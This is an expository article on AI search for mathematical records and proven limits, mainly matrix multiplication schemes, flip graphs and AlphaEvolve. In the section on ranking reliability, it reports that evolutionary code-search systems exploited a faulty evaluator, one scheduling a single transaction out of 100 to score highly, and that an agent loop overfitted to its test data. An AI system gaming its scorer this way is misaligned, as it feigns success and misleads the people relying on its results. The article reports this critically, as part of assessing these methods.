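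Davis also argued that FunSearch applies to a very narrow class of problems, because a person has to supply both a way to score solutions and most of the program. AlphaEvolve still needs a person to supply the scoring method, but it needs less of the program. Georgiev and colleagues used it mainly to find good examples, and for many of their problems it could improve only one of the two bounds. For instance, it could not lower the upper bound of 868 on the kissing number.

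Another criticism was that the language model wrote its functions without being told what the problem was. Davis called this use of a model "remarkable for the shallowness of the mathematical understanding" it seemed to show. This is a fair criticism of the publicity. But if a system with so little understanding could beat a record that specialists had worked on for decades, at least some of the remaining improvements were not very hard to find.

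Davis did praise the exchange with Ellenberg but gave Ellenberg almost all the credit for it. The exchange was possible only because FunSearch writes code that people can read.

Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, think AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent the time to find. They don't recommend it for problems that need deep new ideas, and they acknowledge that experts using conventional methods could probably have matched some of its results. Its main advantage is that it can be applied to many problems, since setting one up usually took at most a few hours. On the lowest-peak problem, a cheap language model beat the published record for a few dollars.

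AlphaEvolve's constructions can also be starting points for proofs. One example is the search for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In a p × p × p grid, for primes p that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set with p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. The previous formula had the same two leading terms plus an unspecified multiple of p, so for p = 101 the improvement is probably on the order of a hundred points in a set of 266,501. Google's Deep Think system then proved that the construction works for every such prime, and its AlphaProof turned one of the Kakeya proofs into a form that a computer could check.

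For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve produced a promising but complicated construction that was hard for Deep Think to analyse. The mathematicians simplified it by hand, added randomness, and got a construction better than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous record.

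## Would other search methods have found the same gains?

AI search broke records that had stood for years, but the learned model may not be the reason. More computing power might have been enough, or anyone who tried again with a reasonable method might have broken them. For AlphaTensor, a test of these explanations began within days, when Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer of Johannes Kepler University Linz responded with a search program that has no neural network and needs no training. The program soon matched both of AlphaTensor's headline results.

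### Flip graphs

The method in Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, starts from a scheme that already works, such as the school method, and keeps rewriting it. Each term of a scheme has the form L·R·P, with L built from A, R from B, and P placing their product in the answer. If two terms have the same L, the program can rewrite them like this:

L·R₁·P₁ + L·R₂·P₂ = L·(R₁ + R₂)·P₁ + L·R₂·(P₂ − P₁)

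The right side adds L·R₂·P₁ in its first term and subtracts it in its second, so the total stays the same. This rewriting step is called a *flip*, and it also works when the terms share R or P instead of L.

A flip saves nothing by itself, but it can produce two terms that have two factors in common, and such terms merge into one. Suppose the scheme also contains the term M·R₂·(P₂ − P₁), where M is another weighted sum of entries of A:

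```
at the start:     L·R₁·P₁  +  L·R₂·P₂  +  M·R₂·(P₂ − P₁)
after the flip:   L·(R₁ + R₂)·P₁  +  L·R₂·(P₂ − P₁)  +  M·R₂·(P₂ − P₁)
after the merge:  L·(R₁ + R₂)·P₁  +  (L + M)·R₂·(P₂ − P₁)
```

At the start, no two of these terms share two factors. After one flip, the last two do, and merging them reduces three multiplications to two.

A *flip graph* is the network of all schemes for one format, linked by flips and merges. The program moves through it by making random flips and merging terms whenever it can. Every step turns one correct scheme into another, so the program never spends time on incorrect ones.

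For 2×2 matrices, eight steps lead from the school method to Strassen's scheme. For 3×3 matrices, Kauers and Moosbauer found nearly 600,000 different schemes exactly four flips from the school method, and none of them allowed a merge. But when random walks could run for up to 10 million steps, more than 95% of them got down to Laderman's 23 multiplications. An ordinary computer can take 100 million steps within minutes.

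These searches usually run over F2, where factors coincide more often because there are fewer possible weights. Researchers then try to convert the result to ordinary numbers by adjusting the weights so that the scheme also works modulo 4, then modulo 8, and so on. Kauers and Moosbauer found more than 100,000 schemes with 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices, but none could be adjusted to work even modulo 4.

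### Repeating AlphaTensor's results

Starting from the school method, Kauers and Moosbauer matched the best known number of multiplications for every format with sides up to 5, except 5×5 by 5×5. These matches included AlphaTensor's 47 for 4×4 matrices over F2 and 76 for 4×5 by 5×5. For 4×4 by 4×5 over F2, they needed 60 multiplications, compared with AlphaTensor's 63.

Finding the 47-multiplication method didn't take much computing power, either. Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F2*, ran a faster version of the same kind of search on a single Nvidia H200 graphics processor. It reduced the school method's 64 multiplications to 47 in all ten runs, taking 40 seconds on average. AlphaTensor took about a week with 1,600 game-playing processes. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because AlphaTensor was learning many formats at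 once and ran on older hardware, but a learned model clearly wasn't needed for this result.

However, Kauers and Moosbauer published their results after AlphaTensor had shown that 47 multiplications were possible. Their random walk doesn't use that result, but knowing it could have influenced which matrix sizes people chose to search and when they gave up. For 4×4 matrices, AlphaTensor's most important contribution may have been to show that the old record was worth trying to beat.

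### The race for 5×5

AlphaTensor did have an advantage on 5×5 matrices, but it didn't last long:

| Date | Multiplications | Field | How the scheme was found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 | any | earlier record |
| Early October 2022 | 96 | F2 | AlphaTensor |
| By 18 October 2022 | 95 | F2 | random walk from AlphaTensor's scheme |
| December 2022 | 97 | any | random walk in a flip graph over F2, then converted |
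| 2024 | 94 | F2 | random walks through smaller formats |
| 2025 | 93 | any | random walks among symmetric schemes |

The Decoder's *Deepmind AlphaTensor record for matrix multiplication held for a good week* (2022) reported the 95-multiplication scheme less than two weeks after its original article on AlphaTensor. Kauers and Moosbauer had started from AlphaTensor's scheme and found the improvement within seconds. The same program got no lower than 97 when it started from the school method. AlphaTensor had therefore reached a part of the flip graph that the random walks had missed, and a short local search found a better scheme nearby.

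Later searches no longer relied on AlphaTensor. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Wood, 2025) describes how Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima reached 94 multiplications for 5×5 matrices. They began with 2×2 matrices and got down to Strassen's seven multiplications. Adding a column to the second matrix takes four more, which gives a scheme with 11 for ⟨2,2,3⟩. They searched from there, enlarged the result, and repeated this until they reached 5×5. This took much less computing time than starting from the school method for 5×5 matrices. They also allowed an occasional step that splits a term in two, which adds a multiplication but can let a stuck search continue.

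Moosbauer and Poole then reached 93 multiplications for 5×5 matrices by considering only schemes with certain symmetries, which made the search space much smaller. Processing speed doesn't easily replace such ideas. The graphics-processor search by Medley and colleagues took more than a billion steps per second but got only to about 108 multiplications in five minutes.

### AlphaEvolve's formats

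Conventional searches have reached at least four of the 14 multiplication counts in AlphaEvolve's table. Kaporin's two schemes give three of them, for 4×4, ⟨2,4,5⟩ and, by extension, ⟨4,4,8⟩. Kauers and Wood reached the fourth, 54 multiplications for ⟨3,4,6⟩, without using AlphaEvolve's scheme.

The search for a ⟨3,4,6⟩ scheme shows how much the starting point matters. Each starting scheme was built by joining schemes for smaller formats. One combination started at 58 multiplications and got no lower than 56, the old record. Another started at 60 and got down to 54.

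For ⟨4,4,5⟩, the 60 that Kauers and Moosbauer found in 2022 is lower than AlphaEvolve's 61, but it works only over F2.

Flip graphs have had trouble reaching some results. A search over F2 can't find schemes that need halves, which, according to Kauers and Wood, rules out four of the 13 new schemes they counted from AlphaEvolve. They used the other nine as starting points and improved several neighbouring formats. For the remaining four, they searched using arithmetic modulo 3 and modulo 5, where halves exist, and matched some records but broke none.

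Khoruzhii, Gelß and Pokutta (2025), in *Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search*, also searched modulo 3 and did not find the 4×4 scheme with 48 multiplications. Their whole project took 1,007 core-days (a core-day is one processor core running for one day), but most of it concerned matrices with special structure, such as symmetric ones. They did find other schemes that need 1/2 as a coefficient, including one that multiplies two symmetric 2×2 matrices with five multiplications instead of six. So flip graph search can reach such schemes in principle, but AlphaEvolve was better at finding the 4×4 scheme.

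### Does the evolutionary loop help?

The available comparisons for AlphaEvolve's other problems all keep the language model and change how the search uses it. They can show whether an elaborate search improves much on asking the model many times, but not what would happen without a learned model.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared three methods on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with $20 spent per method on each problem. The first, ShinkaEvolve, is an open-source evolutionary system similar to AlphaEvolve. The second, repeated sampling, sends the model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. The third, sequential sampling, shows the model earlier programs that ran without errors, chosen at random regardless of score. All three used Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

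Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The evolutionary machinery therefore made little difference at this budget. But this doesn't mean that $20 of sampling could have replaced AlphaEvolve, as four of the problems show:

| Problem | Better | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve (first version) | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
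|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest peak | lower | 1.5099 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Flatness | higher | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Neither sampling method beat the old record on any of these four problems, and ShinkaEvolve did so only on flatness. On the kissing number, all three were far behind. But sequential sampling matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four of the other five problems. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but was probably much larger, and its prompts contained more expert knowledge, so the table can't separate the effect of its search method from the effects of budget and expert knowledge.

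Expert hints in the prompt can matter a lot on their own. ShinkaEvolve found a particular circle packing in all three runs with its usual prompt, which includes such hints, but in only one of three runs with a prompt containing little expert knowledge.

Changing the mathematical formulation also helped more than changing the search method. AlphaEvolve and all three cheaper methods lowered the bound connected with the uncertainty principle by 0.0002, to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions. With the same budget, all three methods they tested lowered the bound to 0.3482, a further improvement nearly 20 times as large as the first.

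### A loop against fifteen separate attempts

Feedback from earlier attempts should help a model by letting it learn from its mistakes. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) tested this on the problem of finding the short DNA pattern that a given protein binds to. Each program's score is the chance that it ranks a real binding region above a decoy, so random guessing would score 0.5.

Smith built an agent that follows the scientific method. In each round it states a hypothesis, predicts the score, writes code, tests it and compares the result with the prediction. The agent's program scored 0.842 on average across 132 proteins, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool, and ran 11 times faster. In a preregistered experiment, Smith then removed parts of the agent's procedure to see which ones had helped. Smith ran each of ten designs ten times, for 15 rounds per run. For comparison, Smith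 collected separate attempts by fresh agents and calculated how well the best of 15 would score on average.

The best of 15 separate attempts would score about 0.846. Seven of the ten designs did not beat that score. The full scientific procedure averaged 0.794 after 15 rounds and used over seven times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The best design averaged 0.890. It was a minimal loop that gave the model only the problem, a starting program, access to the evaluator and its last attempt.

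Most of that advantage disappeared on data that the agents had not used for testing, apparently because the minimal loop had mostly fitted its programs to the test data. On the unused data, its best program scored 0.874, compared with 0.877 for the best program from any loop and 0.876 for the best separate attempt.

Smith concludes that automated research consists of sampling, selecting and recombining what the model already contains. This is a lot to infer from one task and one model, GLM-4.7. The experiment was also too small to detect modest differences between individual designs. But the experiment is strong evidence that a good final program doesn't show that the procedure that produced it was useful.

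### How reliable are these rankings?

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, which is common because runs are expensive. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, show why this is risky. They tested three evolutionary systems on five tasks using the same language model, with 40 independent runs of 200 rounds for each combination of system and task.

On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud computers, a system called EvoX ranked last of the three systems on single runs but first on the best of 40 runs. The best way to split a fixed budget between more runs and longer runs also varied by system. On another task, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 rounds, while OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, did best with 36 runs of 22 rounds.

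More runs also gave the systems more chances to exploit a faulty evaluator. On a task that involved scheduling 100 database transactions, the top program, from the system AdaEvolve, scored more than four times as high as any earlier result by scheduling one transaction and ignoring the other 99. OpenEvolve's best program also left out some transactions. Of the three systems' best programs, only EvoX's scheduled every transaction, and it had the lowest score.

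The strongest evidence that the search method matters comes from agents that plan their own search. Farahbakhsh and colleagues gave AgentDiscover and four rival systems the same model, Claude Opus 5, and the same budgets on a task that Anthropic once used to test job applicants. The goal is to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible on a simulated chip:

| System | Cycles after $25 | Cycles after $50 | Cycles after $100 |
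|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDiscover | 1,016 | 976 | 960 |
| EvoX | 1,225 | 1,153 | 1,098 |
| CORAL | 1,257 | 1,214 | 1,148 |
| OpenEvolve | 1,248 | 1,213 | 1,174 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 1,344 | 1,218 | 1,187 |

AgentDiscover did better with $25 than any of its four rivals did with $100. That comparison used single runs, but the researchers repeated it on nine tasks, and AgentDiscover had the best average on all of them. On five, its worst run beat every rival's best run. None of the rivals was plain repeated sampling, so the results don't show how much of AgentDiscover's advantage a simpler method would have matched.

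On mature problems, the starting point can matter more than whether the search uses an agent or a fixed loop, as Lv and colleagues found on the travelling salesman problem. Their coding agents did far worse than expert software when starting from scratch on problems from two industrial competitions, but the agents beat the human-written algorithms on a factory scheduling problem.

### Why methods stop at the same number

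Different methods often get stuck at the same record, which could mean that the record can't be beaten. For 3×3 matrices, AlphaTensor, AlphaEvolve, flip graphs and SAT solvers (programs that look for values satisfying a list of logical conditions) all stopped at 23 multiplications. SAT solvers combined with local search have produced more than 17,000 different schemes with 23 multiplications (Perminov 2026, *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats*). Over F2, the agreement was a reliable sign, because 23 is now known to be the minimum.

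For 4×4 matrices over ordinary numbers, the agreement between methods was misleading. AlphaTensor and the flip graph search both stopped at 49 multiplications, but neither could produce a scheme whose coefficients include halves, such as the known rational scheme with 48. Similarly, the methods agreed on 0.3521 for the uncertainty problem because they had all been given the same restricted formulation.

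PRISM, a task about distributing language models across processors, may be another example. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe 26.26 as the known optimum, and all five systems they compared reached that score. But in tests by Oved and colleagues, the best of AdaEvolve's 40 runs scored 26.79. If both groups scored programs the same way, either 26.26 is not the optimum or the higher score comes from another flaw in the evaluator.

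### Records that fell when people looked again

Many matrix multiplication records were beaten simply because someone worked on them more. In March 2026, Perminov reported improvements for 79 of the 680 formats with sides from 2 to 16, using flip graph software tested on machines ranging from a 12-core laptop to a 96-core server. One new scheme for ⟨4,4,10⟩ uses 115 multiplications, which gives an exponent slightly lower than Strassen's. Three months later, *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (Perminov, 2026) improved 207 of the same 680 formats.

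Some of the June paper's gains came from combining known schemes more carefully. In one example, Perminov takes a scheme for ⟨2,3,4⟩ with 20 multiplications and applies it to blocks, so that each multiplication becomes a ⟨2,4,2⟩ product. Each product takes 14 multiplications, for a total of 280. But eight of the 20 products form four pairs, and the two products in each pair share a left factor. Each pair can be computed as a single product with a right factor twice as wide, which takes 26 multiplications instead of 28. The four pairs save eight multiplications, which reduces the total to 272.

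So many records fell so quickly because few people had worked on most of these formats. The catalogue of best known schemes has 5,426 entries, far more than specialists could study one by one. Improvements were much rarer among the smallest formats. When Kauers and Wood started from 2×2 matrices and followed 1,245 routes through formats with sides up to 8, they improved the records for only three formats, ⟨2,5,7⟩, ⟨2,6,7⟩ and ⟨2,6,8⟩, by one multiplication each. They suspect that most records for formats close to 2×2 are already optimal. But for two of the three formats, only one route led to the improvement, so a slightly less thorough search could easily have missed it.

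## How close are the records to proven limits?

A failed search can suggest that a record is optimal, but only a lower bound can prove it, and lower bounds are much harder to find than records. Beating a record of 23 multiplications takes a single scheme with 22, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second, while proving that 23 is optimal requires ruling out every scheme with 22.

The number of candidate schemes for multiplying 3×3 matrices with 22 multiplications is finite over F2 but infinite over the rationals or the complex numbers. Each multiplication has 27 weights, nine for each input matrix and nine for the answer, so a scheme with 22 multiplications has 594. Over F2, every weight is 0 or 1, so there are about 10¹⁷⁹ possible schemes, far too many to test one at a time. Rudich and Rousseau (2026), in *Lower Bound of 22 for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication over ℤ*, say that existing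 solvers are good at finding schemes, but that proving none exists is much harder.

Laderman's 1976 scheme multiplies 3×3 matrices using 23 multiplications. In 2003, Markus Bläser proved a lower bound of 19 for every field. That remained the best bound until 2026, so the record could have been up to four multiplications too high. Between March and October 2026, researchers raised the bound over F2 to 20, 21, 22 and finally 23, which proved that Laderman's scheme is optimal over F2.

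### Ruling out schemes by restricting the input

*Automated Lower Bounds for Bilinear Complexity over Finite Fields* (Wang, 2026) introduces the method behind these proofs with 2×2 matrices, the easiest case to follow. Every product in a scheme multiplies a weighted sum of entries of A, called its *first factor*, by a weighted sum of entries of B. Suppose we allow only matrices A for which one product's first factor is zero. That product is then always zero, so the other products must be enough to compute AB for the allowed matrices. If this restricted problem needs at least six products, the full problem needs at least seven.

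A 2×2 scheme over F2 has 15 possible first factors, but symmetries reduce them to two cases. Either the top left entry of A is zero, or its top right and bottom left entries are equal. Imposing both conditions at once leaves these matrices:

```
A = | 0  p |      top row of AB:      p·B21            p·B22
    | p  q |      bottom row of AB:   p·B11 + q·B21    p·B12 + q·B22
```

An extra condition can only make the problem easier, so if this version needs six products, each of the two cases does too. Both entries in the top row are single products, and we can assume that an optimal scheme computes them directly. The bottom row then needs at least four more products, however the scheme reuses the first two. The total is therefore at least six, so the full problem needs at least seven, and Strassen's scheme, which uses seven, is optimal over F2.

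For 3×3 matrices over F2, there are 511 possible first factors and 8,283,458 ways to restrict A by setting some combination of them to zero. Symmetries reduce these restrictions to 496 classes. Wang's program started with the tightest restrictions and worked up to the full problem, using earlier bounds at each stage. In about 40 minutes on a laptop, it proved that the full problem needs at least 20 products.

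The later proofs use the same table of bounds to limit which first factors can occur together. If a scheme has 20 products and a restriction leaves a problem that needs at least 19, the restriction can make at most one product vanish. In Wang (2026), *A Lower Bound of 21 for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication over 𝔽₂*, this shows that the 20 first factors would all have to be different. Similar limits on larger groups of first factors reduce the problem to 35 cases. A computer search found no allowed set of 20 first factors in any of them, so a scheme needs at least 21 products.

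Within ten days, a second group had proved the same bound by a different method. In *A Structural Proof of the Lower Bound 21 for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat each first factor as a 3×3 table of weights and count its independent rows (one, two or three). In any correct scheme, these counts add up to at least 27. With 20 products, the limits on first factors allow only 16 tables with one independent row, one with two and three with three, which add up to exactly 27. But when the total is exactly 27, at most one table can have three independent rows, so no correct scheme with 20 products exists.

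Rudich and Rousseau then raised the bound to 22. They first looked for good schemes for the restricted problems in Wang's table. If a scheme matched the known lower bound for its class, that bound could not go any higher, so they could concentrate on the other classes. They found exact answers for 359 of the 496.

### From 22 to 23

That left one possibility to exclude, a scheme with exactly 22 products. Tomar (2026), in *The Rank of 3×3 Matrix Multiplication over 𝔽₂ Is 23*, excluded it in three stages:

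1. Tomar raised the lower bounds for 111 of the 496 classes. With the new bounds, setting any single first factor to zero leaves a problem that needs at least 21 products, so no two of the 22 products can have the same first factor.
2. A program listed every set of 22 different first factors that satisfies all the limits. There are about 2 × 10³⁸ ways to choose 22 of the 511 first factors. After counting sets related by symmetry only once, 75,327,600 satisfied the limits.
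3. For each of these sets, the program tried to fill in the rest of the scheme, one product at a time. After each choice, it worked out what the remaining products still had to add up to, and it abandoned the attempt if there were too few products left to do that. Every set failed.

Neither proof of the bound of 21 needed the third stage, because the conditions on the first factors were enough to exclude every case.

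A program with a bug could also report that every set failed, so Tomar tested the third stage on cases with a known solution. Given the first factors of a known scheme with 23 multiplications, it found a way to complete the scheme. It also solved 12 easier versions of the problem derived from that scheme. More importantly, the searches produced evidence for each exclusion, about 13 terabytes in total, and Lean programs checked all of it. The computation took about 478,000 processor-hours, or 55 years on one processor. By contrast, an ordinary computer can find a scheme with 23 multiplications in minutes by a random walk from the school method.

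Most of the checks in the first version of the proof ran as compiled code, so they relied on more software than Lean's small trusted core. In a toy example, Tomar got Lean to accept a false statement by using an outdated compiled file. Tomar added safeguards against this and then produced a second proof in which the core verifies every step. The second proof took another 530,000 processor-hours.

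AI did much of this work. Tomar chose the question but says that AI tools helped find the results, plan the proof and carry it out, and that they wrote the programs and both Lean versions. For the bound of 22, Claude wrote the search code and most of a million-line Lean proof. Rudich and Rousseau designed the roughly 1,000 lines that a person has to read to confirm that it proves the right statement. Yang and colleagues attribute their structural argument to Qiushi Engine, an AI research system their team developed. In 2026, AI systems set new records for some formats and helped prove that an existing record for another could not be beaten.

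### What the 3×3 proof does not cover

The bound of 23 also applies to every scheme whose weights are whole numbers. Replacing each even weight with 0 and each odd weight with 1 turns such a scheme into one over F2 with no more multiplications. AlphaTensor and the flip graph searches over F2 therefore could not have found a 3×3 scheme with 22 multiplications.

The argument fails for fractions with even denominators, because a weight such as 1/2 is neither even nor odd. This exception matters because the 48-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices needs halves. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* describes a numerical search that allows such fractions. The search found thousands of schemes with 23 multiplications but none with 22, which is some evidence that 22 is impossible with these fractions too.

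Over the rationals and the complex numbers, the minimum is 21, 22 or 23. In October 2026, Andrey Ivanov released a proof of the lower bound of 21 that holds over every field. Tomar's method lists finite sets of first factors, so it doesn't extend to these infinite fields.

For large matrices, the remaining uncertainty matters only if the minimum is 21. Applied recursively, a 3×3 scheme with 21 multiplications would have an exponent of about 2.771, better than Strassen's 2.807, but one with 22 would have a worse exponent of 2.814. Rudich and Rousseau's bound therefore showed that no 3×3 scheme with whole-number weights can have a lower exponent than Strassen's.

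The proof also covers only schemes, so it does not apply to a method by Andreas Rosowski that multiplies 3×3 tables of ordinary numbers with 21 multiplications. That method relies on swapping the factors in a product, so it does not work when the entries are blocks.

The 3×3 case also shows that having many different schemes at the record is not a sign that a better one exists. For 2×2 matrices, every scheme with seven multiplications is a version of Strassen's under the symmetries of the problem. For 3×3 matrices, *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* counts at least 78,634 schemes with 23 multiplications, none a version of another. Tens of thousands of these have whole-number weights, so they cannot be improved without introducing fractions.

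### Formats with a side of 2

For multiplying a 2×2 matrix by a 2×m one, Shitov used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to find a short proof that at least 7m/2 multiplications are necessary over any field. Yang (2026), in *New lower bounds on tensor rank of (n,2,m) matrix multiplication*, gives a simplified version. (This is Jason Yang, who was not part of the group behind the structural proof.)

The proof counts dimensions. Suppose a scheme uses r products. For any A and B, these products form a list of r numbers, which the scheme's last step combines into the 2m entries of the answer. The lists that this step turns into all zeros form a space with r − 2m dimensions. Lists from matrices A and B whose product is zero account for m of these dimensions, leaving r − 3m. Shitov shows that another m independent directions must fit into two copies of this remaining space, so m ≤ 2(r − 3m), which rearranges to r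 ≥ 7m/2.

Hopcroft and Kerr published a method in 1971 that uses exactly this many multiplications, rounded up to a whole number, so the question is settled for every m. For even m, cutting the second matrix into 2×2 blocks and applying Strassen's scheme to each is optimal.

Three proofs in September 2026 settled the minimum number of multiplications for ⟨3,2,m⟩ with m from 3 to 6. The minimum is 5m, which Hopcroft and Kerr had reached in 1971. Yang first used GPT-6 to extend Shitov's argument and proved that at least 24m/5 multiplications are necessary, which matched the record for m = 3 and m = 4. *A lower bound for ⟨3,2,m⟩ matrix multiplication* (Tsyganov, Parkina and colleagues, 2026) then showed that the number must be strictly greater than 24m/5, which raised the bound for m = 5 from 24 to 25 and matched the record there too. GPT-6 Astra supplied the main idea, and the researchers checked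 the whole proof in Lean. Yang then improved the bound to (24m + 2)/5, which settled m = 6. For m = 7, the minimum could be 34 or 35.

There are 20 formats with sides from 2 to 5, ignoring the order of the sides, which doesn't affect the minimum. These results, together with the older one for 2×2 matrices, settle the minimum for seven of them over every field. AlphaEvolve only matched the records for those seven, which we now know can't be beaten.

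The same results show that a record's age is a poor guide to whether it can be improved. Hopcroft and Kerr's 1971 formula for ⟨n,2,m⟩ gives (3nm + max(n, m))/2 multiplications, rounded up. That is 33 for ⟨2,4,5⟩, 46 for ⟨2,4,7⟩, 52 for ⟨2,4,8⟩ and 48 for ⟨2,5,6⟩, which were the records until AlphaEvolve lowered each by one. The formula was therefore optimal for some formats but not for some slightly larger ones, and until 2026 nobody could prove which formats it was optimal for.

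### How much of the gap AlphaEvolve closed

These new bounds let us calculate the share of the gap closed by each of AlphaEvolve's 14 improvements. For formats ⟨2,n,m⟩ with m ≥ n ≥ 4, Yang's formula gives a limit of (n + 2)m + n − 3, which is 31 for ⟨2,4,5⟩. For the other formats, the table uses the better of two general formulas by Bläser. For two n×n matrices, the better one gives 2n² + n − 2, which is 34 when n is 4. These limits hold over every field.

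| Format | Old record | AlphaEvolve | Proven limit | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨2,4,5⟩ | 33 | 32 | 31 | 1/2 (50%) |
| ⟨2,4,7⟩ | 46 | 45 | 43 | 1/3 (33%) |
| ⟨2,4,8⟩ | 52 | 51 | 49 | 1/3 (33%) |
| ⟨2,5,6⟩ | 48 | 47 | 44 | 1/4 (25%) |
| ⟨3,4,7⟩ | 66 | 63 | 46 | 3/20 (15%) |
| ⟨3,4,6⟩ | 56 | 54 | 40 | 1/8 (13%) |
| ⟨3,5,6⟩ | 70 | 68 | 47 | 2/23 (9%) |
| ⟨4,5,6⟩ | 93 | 90 | 54 | 1/13 (8%) |
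| ⟨3,5,7⟩ | 82 | 80 | 54 | 1/14 (7%) |
| ⟨4,4,4⟩ | 49 | 48 | 34 | 1/15 (7%) |
| ⟨4,4,7⟩ | 87 | 85 | 55 | 1/16 (6%) |
| ⟨4,4,8⟩ | 98 | 96 | 62 | 1/18 (6%) |
| ⟨4,4,5⟩ | 62 | 61 | 41 | 1/21 (5%) |
| ⟨3,4,8⟩ | 75 | 74 | 52 | 1/23 (4%) |

The four formats with a side of 2 have the largest shares, but AlphaEvolve's gains there were no larger than elsewhere. It saved 3.0% of the multiplications for ⟨2,4,5⟩ and 3.2% for ⟨4,5,6⟩, but the shares are 50% and 8%, respectively. Most of the difference comes from the lower bounds, which are recent and tight for formats with a side of 2, but more than 20 years old for the rest.

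AlphaEvolve's results, published in 2025, reduced the record for ⟨2,4,5⟩ from 33 to 32. Bläser's formula gave a lower limit of 28 at the time, so the reduction closed only a fifth of the gap. A year later, Yang proved a limit of 31, which means the same reduction closed half the gap.

At most one more multiplication can be saved for ⟨2,4,5⟩, and at most two or three for the other three formats with a side of 2, so these records are close to their limits. The records for the other ten formats are between 14 and 36 multiplications above the proven limit, but the possible savings may be smaller because a proven limit may not be attainable. For 3×3 matrices, the same kind of calculation before 2026 would have shown a gap of four multiplications between the proven limit of 19 and the record of 23, although over F2 none of those four could be saved.

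### Why 4×4 remains open

The proven lower bound for multiplying 4×4 matrices, 34 multiplications, is of very little use for estimating how much improvement is left. AlphaEvolve reduced the count from 49 to 48. That is a fifteenth of the possible improvement if the true minimum is 34, half if it is 47, and all of it if it is 48.

The method that settled the 3×3 case over F2 is far too slow for 4×4 matrices. Wang says the obstacle is the number of classes of restrictions. A 4×4 matrix over F2 can be restricted in about 1.3 × 10²⁰ ways. Grouping these using the matrix's roughly 813 million symmetries still leaves at least 160 billion classes, compared with 496 for 3×3 matrices.

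AlphaTensor's scheme multiplies 4×4 matrices over F2 with 47 multiplications, so no lower bound over F2 can exceed 47. Showing that 48 is the minimum over the rationals or the complex numbers would therefore need a method other than proving a lower bound over F2.

According to Epoch AI, few people believe that 48 multiplications is the minimum, and no proven lower bound is close to it. But the 47-multiplication scheme over F2 is only weak evidence that a similar scheme exists over other fields, because it relies on cancellations that don't happen in them.

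The known 48-multiplication scheme is also a poor starting point for finding one with 47. A flip needs two products that share a factor, up to a constant multiple. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* reports comparing the three corresponding factors in every pair of products, 3,384 comparisons in all, and finding no match. A flip graph search that starts from this scheme therefore has no flips available and would have to add a multiplication before it could try to remove any.

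## Did the larger results of autumn 2026 show that much was left?

In 2026 AI twice lowered the upper bound on ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication. In August, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered it from 2.371339 to 2.371177. In October, OpenAI published a proof by an unreleased model that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The October reduction was about 750 times as large as the August one.

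In November OpenAI published another AI-written proof, which shows that no method can get the exponent below 9/4. The exponent therefore cannot be lowered further, and we can measure the earlier gains against the true minimum. Before August the record was 0.121339 above that minimum. The August improvement removed 0.000162 of this, or 0.13%. Until November nobody had ruled out an exponent of 2, and the same improvement was only 0.04% of the gap between the earlier record and 2.

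Ignoring constant factors, the August step reduces the number of operations for matrices with 4,096 rows by 0.13%, which matches the other 0.13% only by coincidence. The October step divides the number of operations by about 2.7.

### Forty years with one method

| Date | Method | Upper bound on ω | Distance above 9/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen's 2×2 scheme | 2.8074 | 0.5574 |
| 1986 | laser method | 2.479 | 0.229 |
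| 1990 | laser method, better starting problem | 2.3755 | 0.1255 |
| 2025 | laser method, refined | 2.371339 | 0.1213 |
| August 2026 | the same, tuned with AlphaEvolve | 2.371177 | 0.1212 |
| September 2026 | new lemma | 2.258 | 0.008 |
| October 2026 | new lemma, better starting problem | 2.25 | 0 |

For 40 years, every new record came from the *laser method*, which Strassen invented. It starts from a problem that takes little computation and contains many small, overlapping matrix multiplications. It discards some of them until the rest no longer overlap. From 1990 on, every record used a starting problem devised by Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd. Refinements of the method lowered the bound by a total of 0.0043 in 36 years, and the October improvement was 28 times as large as that total.

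The modern version of the method suits AI search because it turns bounding ω into an optimisation problem. Any valid choice of parameters proves some upper bound, so a program can score every choice. Dupont and colleagues carried the method one level deeper, which raised the number of parameters from about 25,000 to nearly 7 million. Ordinary gradient descent produced 60% of their improvement, and AlphaEvolve then produced the other 40% by rewriting the optimiser. Each version ran for about five hours on one graphics processor. The team expected only modest further gains from this approach and wrote that larger ones would probably need new mathematical ideas.

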